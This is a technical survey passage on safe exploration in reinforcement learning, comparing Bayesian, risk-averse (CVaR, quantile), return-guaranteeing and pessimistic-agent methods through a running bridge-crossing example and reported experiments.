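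At the bridge, the agent draws the sound model with probability 0.7 and crosses. If it draws the trap model, it stays. It never inspects, because an inspection takes a step and is useless to an agent that acts as if the model it drew were true. Staying leaves its belief unchanged, so each new draw gives it the same 70% chance of crossing. The probability that it has crossed within three draws is 0.973. Its chance of harm therefore approaches 0.30, ten times that of the careful plan.

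An agent that uses Thompson sampling and draws a new model at every step will, given enough draws, cross any bridge that it does not consider certain to be a trap. Its expected return can still be close to that of the Bayes-optimal agent, at 0.69 compared with 0.72, but the difference grows when the bridge is more dangerous. If the chance of a trap is 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent stays where it is and gets 0.50. The Thompson sampling agent soon draws the model in which the bridge is sound, so it crosses and averages 0.29.

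Cohen and colleagues explain why Thompson sampling works well where mistakes are reversible. The true model never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. A false model that predicts high rewards loses its weight once the agent draws it and acts on its predictions. In an environment with traps, acting on a false model even once can leave the agent unable to recover. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) gives counterexamples in which Thompson sampling is too optimistic, and reports that it performed poorly on a task where it failed to account for risk.

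### Approximating the Bayes-optimal plan

Thompson sampling is popular because exact planning is feasible only for tiny problems. If an agent has four actions and each can lead to five next states, each step has 20 possible outcomes, and ten steps have about ten trillion possible histories. Many of these histories lead to different beliefs, and each belief needs its own value. Fellows and colleagues add that, in a large environment, it is also hard to maintain a posterior over complete transition models and to average predictions over it.

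Guez and colleagues' method, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), simulates only some of the histories. Each simulation draws one model from the current belief and runs it forward to a fixed depth. The program then uses the return to update a running average for each action taken. Most simulations follow branches that have produced high returns, but the program occasionally tries the others.

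The simulations never update the belief, which saves a great deal of computing, but they still give the right answer. Suppose that 1,000 simulations of the bridge example begin with an inspection. The report is "sound" in about 660 of them, and about 630 of those 660 have drawn a model in which the bridge is sound. The average return for crossing after a "sound" report is therefore taken over models of which 95% have a sound bridge, the share that Bayes' rule gives.

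Guez and colleagues proved that these averages approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. In a maze designed by Dearden and colleagues, BAMCP collected 965 points with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The best earlier result in their comparison was 818, and a method that plans with an average model and an exploration bonus got 185. With few simulations, however, the search can miss a rare danger. For example, 1,000 simulations have a 37% chance of never drawing a model whose probability is 0.001.

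Dearden and colleagues use a quicker estimate, based on the value of information. They sample a set of models, compute the value of each action in each model as if that model were known, and average each action's values across the models. They then add to each average the action's value of perfect information, which is how much the agent expects to gain from learning that action's true value. The agent gains only if learning this value would change its choice of action.

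This rule fails at the bridge. In the sound model, the agent can stay for one step and then cross, which is worth 0.95. In the trap model, staying is worth 0.5. Staying averages 0.815, compared with 0.765 for inspecting and 0.70 for crossing. Adding the value of perfect information brings the totals to 0.89 for staying, 0.82 for inspecting and 0.83 for crossing. The agent stays because the estimate assumes that one step later it will know which model is true. It learns nothing by staying, so it makes the same choice at every later step.

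Other approximations err towards optimism. The Best of Sampled Set (BOSS) algorithm, for example, draws several models and combines them optimistically. If it draws five models at the bridge, there is a 99.8% chance that the bridge is sound in at least one of them, which is enough to make crossing look safe. Even with a trap probability of 0.9, the chance is 41%. Such approximations can be efficient where mistakes are reversible, but they remove the weighing of risks that made Bayes-optimal planning attractive.

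### Giving the bad models extra weight

A Bayes-optimal agent counts a bad model in proportion to its probability. A risk-averse agent counts it for more. A common way to do this is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which is the average return over the worst share q of outcomes. With q = 0.2, it is the average of the worst fifth. With q = 1, it is the ordinary expected return, and as q approaches 0 only the worst possible outcome counts. Formally, let the u-quantile of the return Z be the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ u. Then

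CVaR_q(Z) = (1/q) ∫₀^q (u-quantile of Z) du

An equivalent definition of CVaR makes the calculations easier. CVaR is the lowest expected return an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/q, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) lets the adversary change only the probabilities of the models. With q = 0.5 at the bridge, the adversary can raise the chance of a trap from 0.3 to 0.6. The table above shows that the agent should then inspect, for a value of 0.585. With q = 0.3 or less, the adversary can make the trap certain, so the agent stays. As q falls, the agent switches from inspecting to staying at q = 0.38, where the adjusted chance of a trap is 0.79.

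Sharma and colleagues leave the randomness within each model unchanged because they assume that the designer knows it well. They argue that the belief over models, however, is always wrong in a sense, since only one model is true. They tested the method on a simulated patient with 20 levels of health, the lowest of which was death. The planner could choose among three treatments, to which the patient might respond in any of 15 ways. The planner with q = 1 did best when the prior was accurate, but its results could worsen quickly when the responses came from a different distribution. With q = 0.2, the results depended less on the prior but were worse when it was accurate. Setting q to 0.6 lost little performance when the prior was accurate and still helped when it was not.

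Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return, so their agent is also averse to bad luck within a model. Their adversary can multiply the probabilities of models and transitions by chosen factors, but the product of the factors for a model and all the transitions along a history may not exceed 1/q. At the bridge, the adversary can make both a trap and a false report more likely. With q = 0.5, this lowers the value of inspecting from 0.585 to 0.54, and the agent now stays whenever q is below 0.45. This version is more natural for preventing harm, since a crash damages the robot just as much whether bad luck or a wrong model caused it.

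The planner adapts BAMCP to the game against the adversary. In one experiment, a simulated car chose a route along four kinds of road with initially unknown travel times. It lost reward for time spent driving and gained 80 on arrival. The table gives results over 2,000 trips.

| Planner | Average return | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return (q = 1) | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
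| CVaR with q = 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| CVaR with q = 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The most cautious planner's average return was about 40% lower, but its return on the worst trips was four times as high. In a betting game where the odds were probably good, the planner with q = 0.03 ended with an average of 10.00 units, the amount it started with, so it had hardly bet. The planner that maximised expected return averaged 59.4 units but had nothing left in the worst 3% of games.

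This caution takes more computation. The car's planner took 205 to 256 seconds per trip instead of 74. It also has to compute the posterior at every point of the search, which rules out complex priors.

CVaR does not cap the chance of harm either. With q = 0.5, the agent at the bridge still accepts the careful plan's 3% chance of harm. With q = 0.3, it avoids the risk by staying where it is. It then gets no evidence, so its belief never changes and it never crosses, even if the bridge is sound.

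### Caution that fades with experience

In *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, published in May 2026, Song, Wang and Zhou try to avoid this standstill by changing the agent's caution as it learns. They use a quantile instead of CVaR, and apply it at every step:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ × (q-quantile of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)) ]

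The agent takes the quantile over the posterior distribution of the transition probabilities. With q = 0.1, it values an action at the level it is 90% sure the action will reach. A low q therefore penalises actions that the agent knows little about, a q near 0.5 is roughly neutral, and a high q gives little-known actions a bonus. For a fixed q, the penalty or bonus shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

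The value here depends only on the state s, whereas in a Bayes-adaptive MDP it also depends on the belief b. The planner keeps the belief fixed while it looks ahead, so it assigns no value to what the agent might learn, and any incentive to explore has to come from q.

Song and colleagues use two examples to show why no fixed q is right. Their examples don't specify numbers, so the calculations here use a discount factor of 0.9, a safe action with a reward of 0.5 a step, and a 0.8 probability that the good model is true. In the first example, a risky action leads to a reward of 1 a step forever in the good model and −0.5 a step forever in the bad one. Its expected value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it and accepts a 20% chance of disaster. If q is 0.2 or below, the quantile is the bad outcome, so the agent chooses the safe action.

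In the other example, the agent can first visit a place that reveals which model is true. From there it can gamble, which earns 1 per step in the good model and 0 in the bad one, or keep collecting 0.5 per step. A Bayes-adaptive agent would make the visit, which is worth 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.74. An agent with q fixed at 0.2 or below would not, because its planner uses its current belief even for decisions after the visit, so the gamble looks worthless and the visit looks like a wasted step. The agent takes the safe action, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again, which Song and colleagues call a self-confirming trap. If the good model is true, the agent loses 0.31 per step compared with the best policy, for as long as it runs.

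Their remedy is to raise q over time, and to raise it sooner for actions that the agent has seldom tried. At the k-th round of planning, the level for an action in a given state is

q = max{ 1 − κ × (relative visits) × ln(2k)/√k, q_min }

Relative visits are the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, divided by the average over all state-action pairs, with untried pairs counted as one visit. The designer chooses the sensitivity κ and the floor q_min. In one experiment, κ was 10, the floor was 0.2, and the agent planned about 900 times in 4,500 steps. An action with an average number of visits stayed at the floor throughout. The level for an action the agent had never tried would be about 0.7 after 1,000 steps and 0.96 by the end, which is strongly optimistic.

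Song and colleagues proved that the regret of this method over T steps, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the bound is tight, an agent that runs four times as long has about twice the total regret and half the regret per step. A larger κ makes the agent more cautious early on and raises the bound.

The bound does not protect against traps. It measures regret at each step against the best policy from the agent's current state, so the regret stops growing once the agent is in a trap.

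The experiments compared the adaptive method with posterior sampling and with fixed q levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, using 100 runs of each. In the RiverSwim environment, the agent starts at one end of a chain of states, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 a step, and must reach the other end for a much larger one. With six states, the agent with q = 0.1 stayed near the start and earned close to 0.005 a step. With ten states, all three fixed levels kept the agent there. Pessimism cannot be the only cause, since 0.5 is roughly neutral. A planner that assigns no value to learning also tends to stay near the start. The adaptive method reached the far end more quickly than posterior sampling and had less regret.

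The other environment, a version of FrozenLake, is a slippery four-by-four grid with holes and a tempting shortcut. The shortcut drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the version, and each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.2. Posterior sampling had the most regret, because it sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. A fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. In a version without the shortcut, κ made little difference, with values of 5, 10 and 15 giving total regrets of 297, 291 and 288.

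An agent needs about five attempts to get out of one of these holes, so the experiments tested mistakes that take time to recover from, but not permanent ones. Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration, where they say the danger is a property of the environment. The risk they study comes from having too little data and shrinks as data accumulate.

At the bridge, the agent's uncertainty is epistemic, but waiting does not reduce it, and a wrong guess cannot be undone. Under the adaptive rule, the agent would stay at first, but its quantile level for crossing would keep rising as long as it had never tried to cross. Once the level passed 0.3, the quantile for crossing would jump from 0 to 1, and the agent would cross without inspecting, even though the chance of a trap was still 30%.

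## Exploring only where the way back is likely to exist

The bridge is dangerous because the agent may be unable to walk back over it. Moldovan and Abbeel designed their 2012 method for this kind of danger. Their agent may explore anywhere from which it could probably return. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such methods as exploring only an ergodic part of the environment.

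### Being able to go home at any time

The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy. At a random moment its operators recall it, and it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level p_safe if there is a return policy π for which

Σₘ P(m | D) × P(the agent gets home | m, π) ≥ p_safe

The second factor averages over randomness within the model and the time of the recall. For a helicopter learning to fly, p_safe is the required chance that it can land safely whenever someone ends the experiment, perhaps because fuel is running low. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because in most environments a very unlucky sequence of events could break the machine.

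The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the agent explores for about 100 steps on average. Later dangers therefore count for less. A policy that is certain to enter a trap at step 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63 chance of being home before then, so it meets a required safety level of 0.6. The method also works with a fixed recall time.

The definition doesn't take reward into account. It rules out going through a one-way door to a permanently high reward, and it allows an agent to break things along the way if it can still return. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed two alternatives. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings could keep its expected revenue high enough to cover its costs. A helicopter could stay within the speeds and angles from which experienced pilots say it would land safely if its controls shut down. The 2012 method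 can also enforce these requirements, alone or in combination, or require a return within a fixed number of steps.

### Why safety belongs to policies

Safety depends on the whole policy, so labeling each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones is not enough, though it would be simpler. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies start with the same action, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. The difference can come from how often the agent takes a risk. If a ledge gives way on 5% of crossings, an agent that crosses once survives with probability 0.95, but one that crosses ten times survives with probability 0.60.

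The definition also requires a single return policy for all the models. A different return policy for each model would not be enough, because the agent does not know which model is correct.

Researchers in formal verification study a similar problem. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs that share their states and actions but have different transition probabilities. The task is to find one policy that succeeds in all of them. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) is about when a single policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment.

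Acting randomly can help with this. Suppose the way home is through one of two doors, and the agent does not know which one is locked. Always pushing the left door gets it home in only half of its models, while tossing a coin before each push eventually gets it home in all of them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proves that in some cases a randomised policy has a better chance of success in each of two environments than any deterministic policy, and that unlimited memory can also help. Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy can be random but has no memory, since it chooses each action from the current state alone.

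### Why an exact check takes too long

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that checking safety exactly is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. They showed this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a question about getting home. A small 3SAT puzzle is

(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)

The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every bracket true. This example is easy because setting B to true is enough. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible assignments.

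The environment has a column of three squares for each bracket, one square per entry, and the columns are lined up between a start square S and the home square D. The agent can leave a square in a column only if that square's entry is true. It can always move from D to S. It believes all combinations of true and false are equally likely.

One possible policy is to go from D to S and wait there. When the recall comes, the agent has to pass through one square in every column to get home. It can do this in some model only if some combination makes every bracket true. Anyone who can tell whether this policy has any chance of a safe return can therefore solve the puzzle.

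Finding a safe policy is easy in this environment, since the agent can stay at home, but checking whether a policy that leaves home is safe is hard. The proof uses a very low safety level, because with 50 variables the chance of getting home could be as small as 2⁻⁵⁰. The difficulty remains at higher levels. For example, if the way home is open in 90% of the models and depends on the puzzle in the rest, it is just as hard to tell whether the chance of getting home is above 0.9.

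The difficulty comes from not knowing the transition probabilities. The 2011 paper shows that when they are known, it is enough to solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Multiple-environment MDPs are hard as well. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) covers a broad class of goals about which states the agent visits infinitely often. Deciding whether one policy meets such a goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. If the agent cannot fully observe its state, no algorithm can always decide the question.

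### A cautious estimate

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact check with a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They plan in the averaged model, which can badly overstate that chance, and correct for this with a penalty on every move whose result is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

Here P is the transition probability in one model, p is its average over the models, and E is the average under the belief. The penalty is zero if all the models agree about the move and becomes more negative the more they disagree.

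They proved that the total reward in the averaged model, with σ added at every step, never exceeds the true expected total under the belief. This holds for every policy if the expected total in each model lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of getting home does. The averaged model gives a different total because where a move leads and what happens next both depend on the model, and averaging ignores that link. The exact correction for one possible next state is the average of (P − p) times the value of that state in the same model. This value is hard to compute, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the product is never lower than min(0, P − p).

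In the grid case described earlier, one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way home, so the true chance of returning is 0.8. The models disagree about whether the agent can climb onto that square, and the penalty for trying is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. A failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. If v is the estimated chance of getting home, then

v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

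which gives v = 0.6. Without the penalty the answer would be 1, because in the averaged model the agent can keep trying until the climb succeeds.

The step east is therefore safe at a level of 0.8, but Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm takes it only when the required level is 0.6 or lower. At a required level of 1.0 the algorithm does not take it, although there is much more to discover in the east.

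If the return depends on one move that is possible with probability q, the bound is 2q − 1, so the estimated chance of failure is twice the true one. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed that half the penalty would have been enough in their grid worlds. If the move is possible in only half the models, like the climb out of the pit whose walls may be rough or smooth, the estimated chance of return is 0.

The errors add up along a route. If the way home crosses ten doubtful squares and the agent can pass each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the true chance of getting home is 0.90 and the bound is 0.80.

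If the agent crosses the bridge at once and is then recalled, it gets home with probability 0.70, and the lower bound on that probability is 0.40. If it first inspects the bridge and gets the report "sound", the probability is 0.955 and the bound is 0.91. With p_safe = 0.9, the agent is therefore allowed to cross only after a good report. With p_safe = 0.95, it is not allowed to cross even then, because the bound is below the threshold although the true probability is above it.

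### Planning the trip and the way back

At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Make the current state the new home, and update the belief with the latest observations.
2. Compute σ for every action in every state, and an exploration bonus for actions that would reveal something new.
3. Solve the return problem in the averaged model, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and σ for every move on the way. This gives a return policy, and for each state s a lower bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from there.
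4. Find the exploration policy with the highest total of expected reward and bonus, subject to the safety constraint.
5. Take one action, and start again unless there is nothing left to explore.

The safety constraint in step 4 is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ((1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ)) ] ≥ p_safe

where E is now an average over trips in the averaged model. The probability that the recall comes at step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the first term is the estimated chance of getting home from wherever the agent is at that moment. The second term allows for uncertainty about where the outward trip leads.

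The return problem does not depend on the exploration policy, so the program can solve it first, as an ordinary MDP. Step 4 is then a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. The solution is usually a policy with some random actions, and in tests this sometimes made the agent wander. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had the agent take the safest action the policy allows. The designer can use any exploration method based on bonuses, including R-max.

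The planner does not account for future changes in its belief, so only the bonus leads the agent to inspect the bridge. The guarantee is also only that, at each step, the agent can probably get back to where it is now, so it may not be able to get back to where it began. If every step actually carried a 2% risk of losing the way back, the chance of still having one after 100 steps would be only 0.13.

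### Random grids and Martian terrain

In the grid experiments, whenever the agent entered a new square, it saw the exact heights of the neighbouring squares. Its bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unseen squares that the move would reveal. In one grid, the agent did not go south-east at first because it had found no way back. It went once it had seen more of the map and found one. An explorer without the constraint went south-east at once. That step was safe, but the next one was not, and the explorer got stuck.

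Moldovan and Abbeel then generated random grids from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, in which on average 20%, 40% or 60% of the squares were walls. They ran 1,000 trials on the smallest size and 20 on the largest. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the grid that the agent explored.

The simulated Mars rover had 15,000 steps to explore an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares. It could measure the height of a square to within about 2 centimetres from 20 metres away, and to within about 10 centimetres from 100 metres away. A measurement from the next square could therefore remove most of the uncertainty left by the orbital map. The table shows how much the rover learned, measured by the reduction in the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of its height map.

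| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

At a level of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without a constraint, and at 0.70 it learned eleven times as much. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the prior always gives some probability to a slope being too steep to climb.

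The constraint helped because the unconstrained planner uses the averaged model. In that model, even a small chance of climbing out of a crater makes entering it look like only a delay, and the planner gets a bonus for exploring the unseen ground inside.

The rover still learned less at the stricter level of 0.98 than at 0.70. It learned least with no requirement, so it must also be possible to set the level too low, but Moldovan and Abbeel report no results for levels between 0.70 and no requirement. The true risk at 0.70 may have been smaller than 30%. If the way back depends on one doubtful climb, an estimate of 0.70 corresponds to a true chance of return of 0.85.

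Planning all 15,000 steps took seven hours of computing without the constraint, about a day with it set at 0.98, and almost two days at 0.90. The 0.90 run averaged about eleven seconds per step, which is short compared with the more than 16 minutes the rover takes to drive 20 metres.

The experiments measured how much the rover learned, but not how often it could have returned when recalled, so they do not show whether a level of 0.98 gave the rover a 98% chance of returning. The Mars results cover a single area, with one figure for each level. In both experiments the heights fully determined which moves succeeded, so neither tested the method on a rover that sometimes slips. The agent also knew the exact rule connecting heights to moves.

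### Guaranteeing the whole run

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, set a stricter standard by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They warn that a separate guarantee for each step is not enough.

Their agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not which ones lead to danger later. They compare this delayed danger to the position of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen. An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the agent can return to a known safe area with probability 1 without doing anything dangerous on the way.

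The agent learns about untried actions from similar safe ones, as the novice helicopter pilot does. The designer supplies a limit on how much the transition probabilities of any two state-action pairs can differ. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, this agent doesn't need to know the rule that determines its moves, and its moves can be random. It uses confidence intervals instead of a prior.

To be certain of a way back, the agent has to know every possible result of an action. It can learn them all only if none is too rare, so the designer must also supply a minimum probability τ for each possible result. With τ = 0.1, the chance of missing a particular result in 44 tries is below 1%. Every way back must also closely resemble something inside the area that is already safe. Roderick and colleagues call some of their assumptions strong and argue that the guarantee requires them.

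The agent first plans as if all unknown transitions were favourable. If the plan stays within the safe area, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it tries only the actions that could show whether the plan is safe, so it does not have to explore everything.

Roderick and colleagues tested their method on islands surrounded by dangerous squares and in a platform game where a bad jump leads to a fall. It never reached an unsafe state in either. R-max reached an average of 5,016 unsafe states on the islands and 542 in the game, and ε-greedy reached 915 and 768. When the researchers restricted R-max and ε-greedy to the safe area, neither method reached an unsafe state, but both took many more poor actions before learning the task.

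The agent also avoids what Roderick and colleagues call safe islands, areas without danger that it could enter but not leave, because entering one could make it miss better rewards elsewhere.

### Ways back without a prior

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) finds the states with a way back by working outwards from a safe set, one move at a time. Bıyık and colleagues do the same when the transitions are unknown but deterministic, using their limit on how much the results of similar actions can differ. A state joins the safe set if at least one action from it can lead only to states already in the set.

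They tested this on two simulated jumping robots. One could make long jumps on ground with deep mud at the edges, and random exploration got it stuck after a few actions. The other could make only short jumps, on hills whose lower slopes pushed it back towards the middle. Random exploration never trapped this second robot, and choosing randomly among only the safe actions expanded the safe set more slowly than unrestricted random exploration did. Requiring a way back therefore helps exploration only where the agent would otherwise be likely to get stuck.

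The choice among safe actions mattered too. One version of the hill robot chose the actions expected to enlarge the safe set most. It extended the set to 6.2 units on one side but only 1.7 on the other, because it never left the edge where it was making progress. Choosing the actions that most reduced total uncertainty worked better on both kinds of ground, though no method found the whole safe area within 600 actions. Both robots moved along a line, and Bıyık and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

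### Slips and continuous motion

A robot that slips may miss the square it was aiming for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a condition on where the robot might end up. For example, if one move in ten on ice carries a rover a square too far, the rover can head for a square only if the one beyond it is also safe and has a way back. The robot knows the probabilities of slipping but not which squares are unsafe.

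To find the squares with a way back, the program keeps each square where some action might move the robot towards the safe set and cannot move it outside the squares still under consideration. It repeats this check on the remaining squares until it removes no more. From any remaining square, the robot can return to the safe set with probability 1, however often it slips, although this may take a long time.

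Their version for continuous spaces drops the requirement of a way back, because exact sets of states are hard to track there. The robot still avoids unsafe places, but it may get stuck before it finishes its task. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) keeps the requirement for continuous motion. One of its examples is a pendulum that can swing only anticlockwise, so it cannot return by reversing. The guarantee that the agent will explore everything it can safely reach and return from also assumes that it can steer close enough to the edge of the area it knows to be safe.

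### Learning the way back by trial

An agent can also learn to return by practising. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy, and the agent stops an attempt when the reset policy seems unlikely to succeed. Early in training, the reset policy is still poor and can miss a dangerous state, in which case someone has to put the robot back by hand.

The agent treats its situation as irreversible after N failed attempts to reset. A small N makes it call for help unnecessarily, while a large N makes a trapped agent keep trying for longer without learning anything. The best value depends on how burdensome each rescue is.

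## Judging an action by the worst model that is still plausible

An agent that can always return to its starting state can still do other kinds of damage, and its designer would have to describe each kind in advance to rule it out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that probably avoids disasters nobody has described. The agent judges each plan by how well it would do in the worst model the agent still considers plausible.

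### The pessimistic agent

Like Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, this one has a possibly infinite list of models that includes the true environment. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability.
2. Take models from the top until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
3. For every plan, find the lowest expected return that any of these models gives it.
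4. Choose the plan for which this lowest return is highest.

The number β is the pessimism level. Once a model is in the set, its probability no longer matters, so a model with a weight of 0.01 can determine the result as easily as one with a weight of 0.9. CVaR, by contrast, still depends on the weights. Leaving some models out is important because, for any action, a long enough list contains a model in which that action is fatal. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible case did more harm than good.

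In the crossing example, the sound model has a weight of 0.7 and the trap model 0.3. With β = 0.95, the agent has to consider both.

| Plan | Return if the bridge is sound | Return if it is a trap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect, then follow the report | 0.855 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Inspect, then stay anyway | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent stays. It doesn't inspect the bridge because, if the bridge is a trap, staying is the best plan and inspecting first would lose one step of reward. The agent would still act on an inspection by somebody else. If it received a report of "sound", the sound model's weight would rise to 0.955, which is more than β on its own, so the agent would drop the trap model and cross.

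No pessimism level β makes the agent inspect. If β is 0.7 or more, the agent considers both models and stays. If β is lower, it considers only the sound model and crosses at once.

### When the agent asks its mentor

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. The agent updates its beliefs about how the mentor behaves whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and computes the return that this mentor would get in this environment. It asks the mentor to act when that return exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, meaning every plan looks disastrous in some plausible model.

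Suppose the agent at the bridge knows that its mentor would inspect and then follow the report. With probability 0.7 the agent draws the sound model, in which the mentor would get 0.855, or 0.355 more than the 0.5 for staying. It then asks if the random amount is smaller than 0.355, which happens about 18% of the time. If it draws the trap model, the mentor would get 0.405, which is less than 0.5, so it does not ask. The agent therefore asks on about one step in eight. It soon gets its inspection and crosses if the report is "sound".

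Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes. The proof relies on the predictions of all the models in the plausible set converging to the truth for actions the agent keeps taking. The agent's pessimism therefore fades for familiar actions but can last for untried ones.

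The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability at every step, earning 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The mentor averages 0.75, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a cautious agent should also outperform people in more complex environments, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

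### Why the true model keeps its weight

Under Bayes' rule, misleading observations can lower the weight of the true model, but they are unlikely ever to lower it very far, and the agent's safety depends on this.

Let w be the true model's current weight. Suppose that an observation o has probability μ(o) under the true model and P(o) under the agent's belief. After observing o, the agent changes the weight to w × μ(o)/P(o), so the inverse of the weight becomes P(o)/(w × μ(o)). Observations really do occur with the probabilities μ(o), so the expected value of the new inverse is

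Σₒ μ(o) × P(o)/(w × μ(o)) = Σₒ P(o)/w = 1/w

The expected new inverse is the same as the old one, though it can be lower if the agent expects observations that the true model rules out. For example, if the bridge is sound, the inverse starts at 1/0.7 = 1.43. An inspection changes it to 1.05 with probability 0.9 and to 4.86 with probability 0.1, so the average is still 1.43.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Bengio and colleagues, who rely on the same property, compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, a buyer could make an expected profit by holding the stock until it did. The same reasoning applies to the inverse weight, so the chance that it ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of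 the true model never falls below δ times its prior weight, whatever policy the agent follows.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the failure of a whole power grid. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be the same environment except that every reward after E happens is zero. The proof that the agent probably never causes E has four steps.

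1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. Call this ratio c_E. The weight of μ_E is always c_E times the weight of μ.
2. The weight of μ probably never falls far below its prior w(μ), so the weight of μ_E probably never falls far below c_E × w(μ).
3. The models that the agent leaves out have less than 1 − β of the posterior between them. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent cannot have left it out.
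4. With μ_E in the set, any plan that causes E now has a worst-case return of zero. If some other plan has a worst-case return above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks its mentor.

The argument fails only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below. By the martingale property, the chance of this is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)). The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is therefore at least

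1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ))

The list of models only has to contain μ_E. The designer does not have to describe E, and nobody has to recognise it when it happens. Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ that also checks for E stays within those limits if the check takes little enough time and memory, so μ_E is then on the list. The proof also covers many events at once. If the weight of μ stays high enough to protect against one event, it protects against every event with an equal or larger c_E.

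The mentor can still cause E. If the mentor never would, then E probably never happens.

### What the guarantee costs

The prior weight of μ_E, one model among very many, is c_E × w(μ), and the guarantee requires 1 − β to be much smaller than this. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, and describing E takes 20 bits. Then c_E is about one in a million. If w(μ) is 0.01, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a large negative number, which guarantees nothing.

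The designer can raise w(μ) by letting the mentor choose the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5, then 1 − β could be fifty times larger. But the mentor's data can't distinguish μ from models that differ from it only after actions the mentor never takes. The data also can't raise c_E as long as E has not happened, so the guarantee is always weaker for events that take longer to describe.

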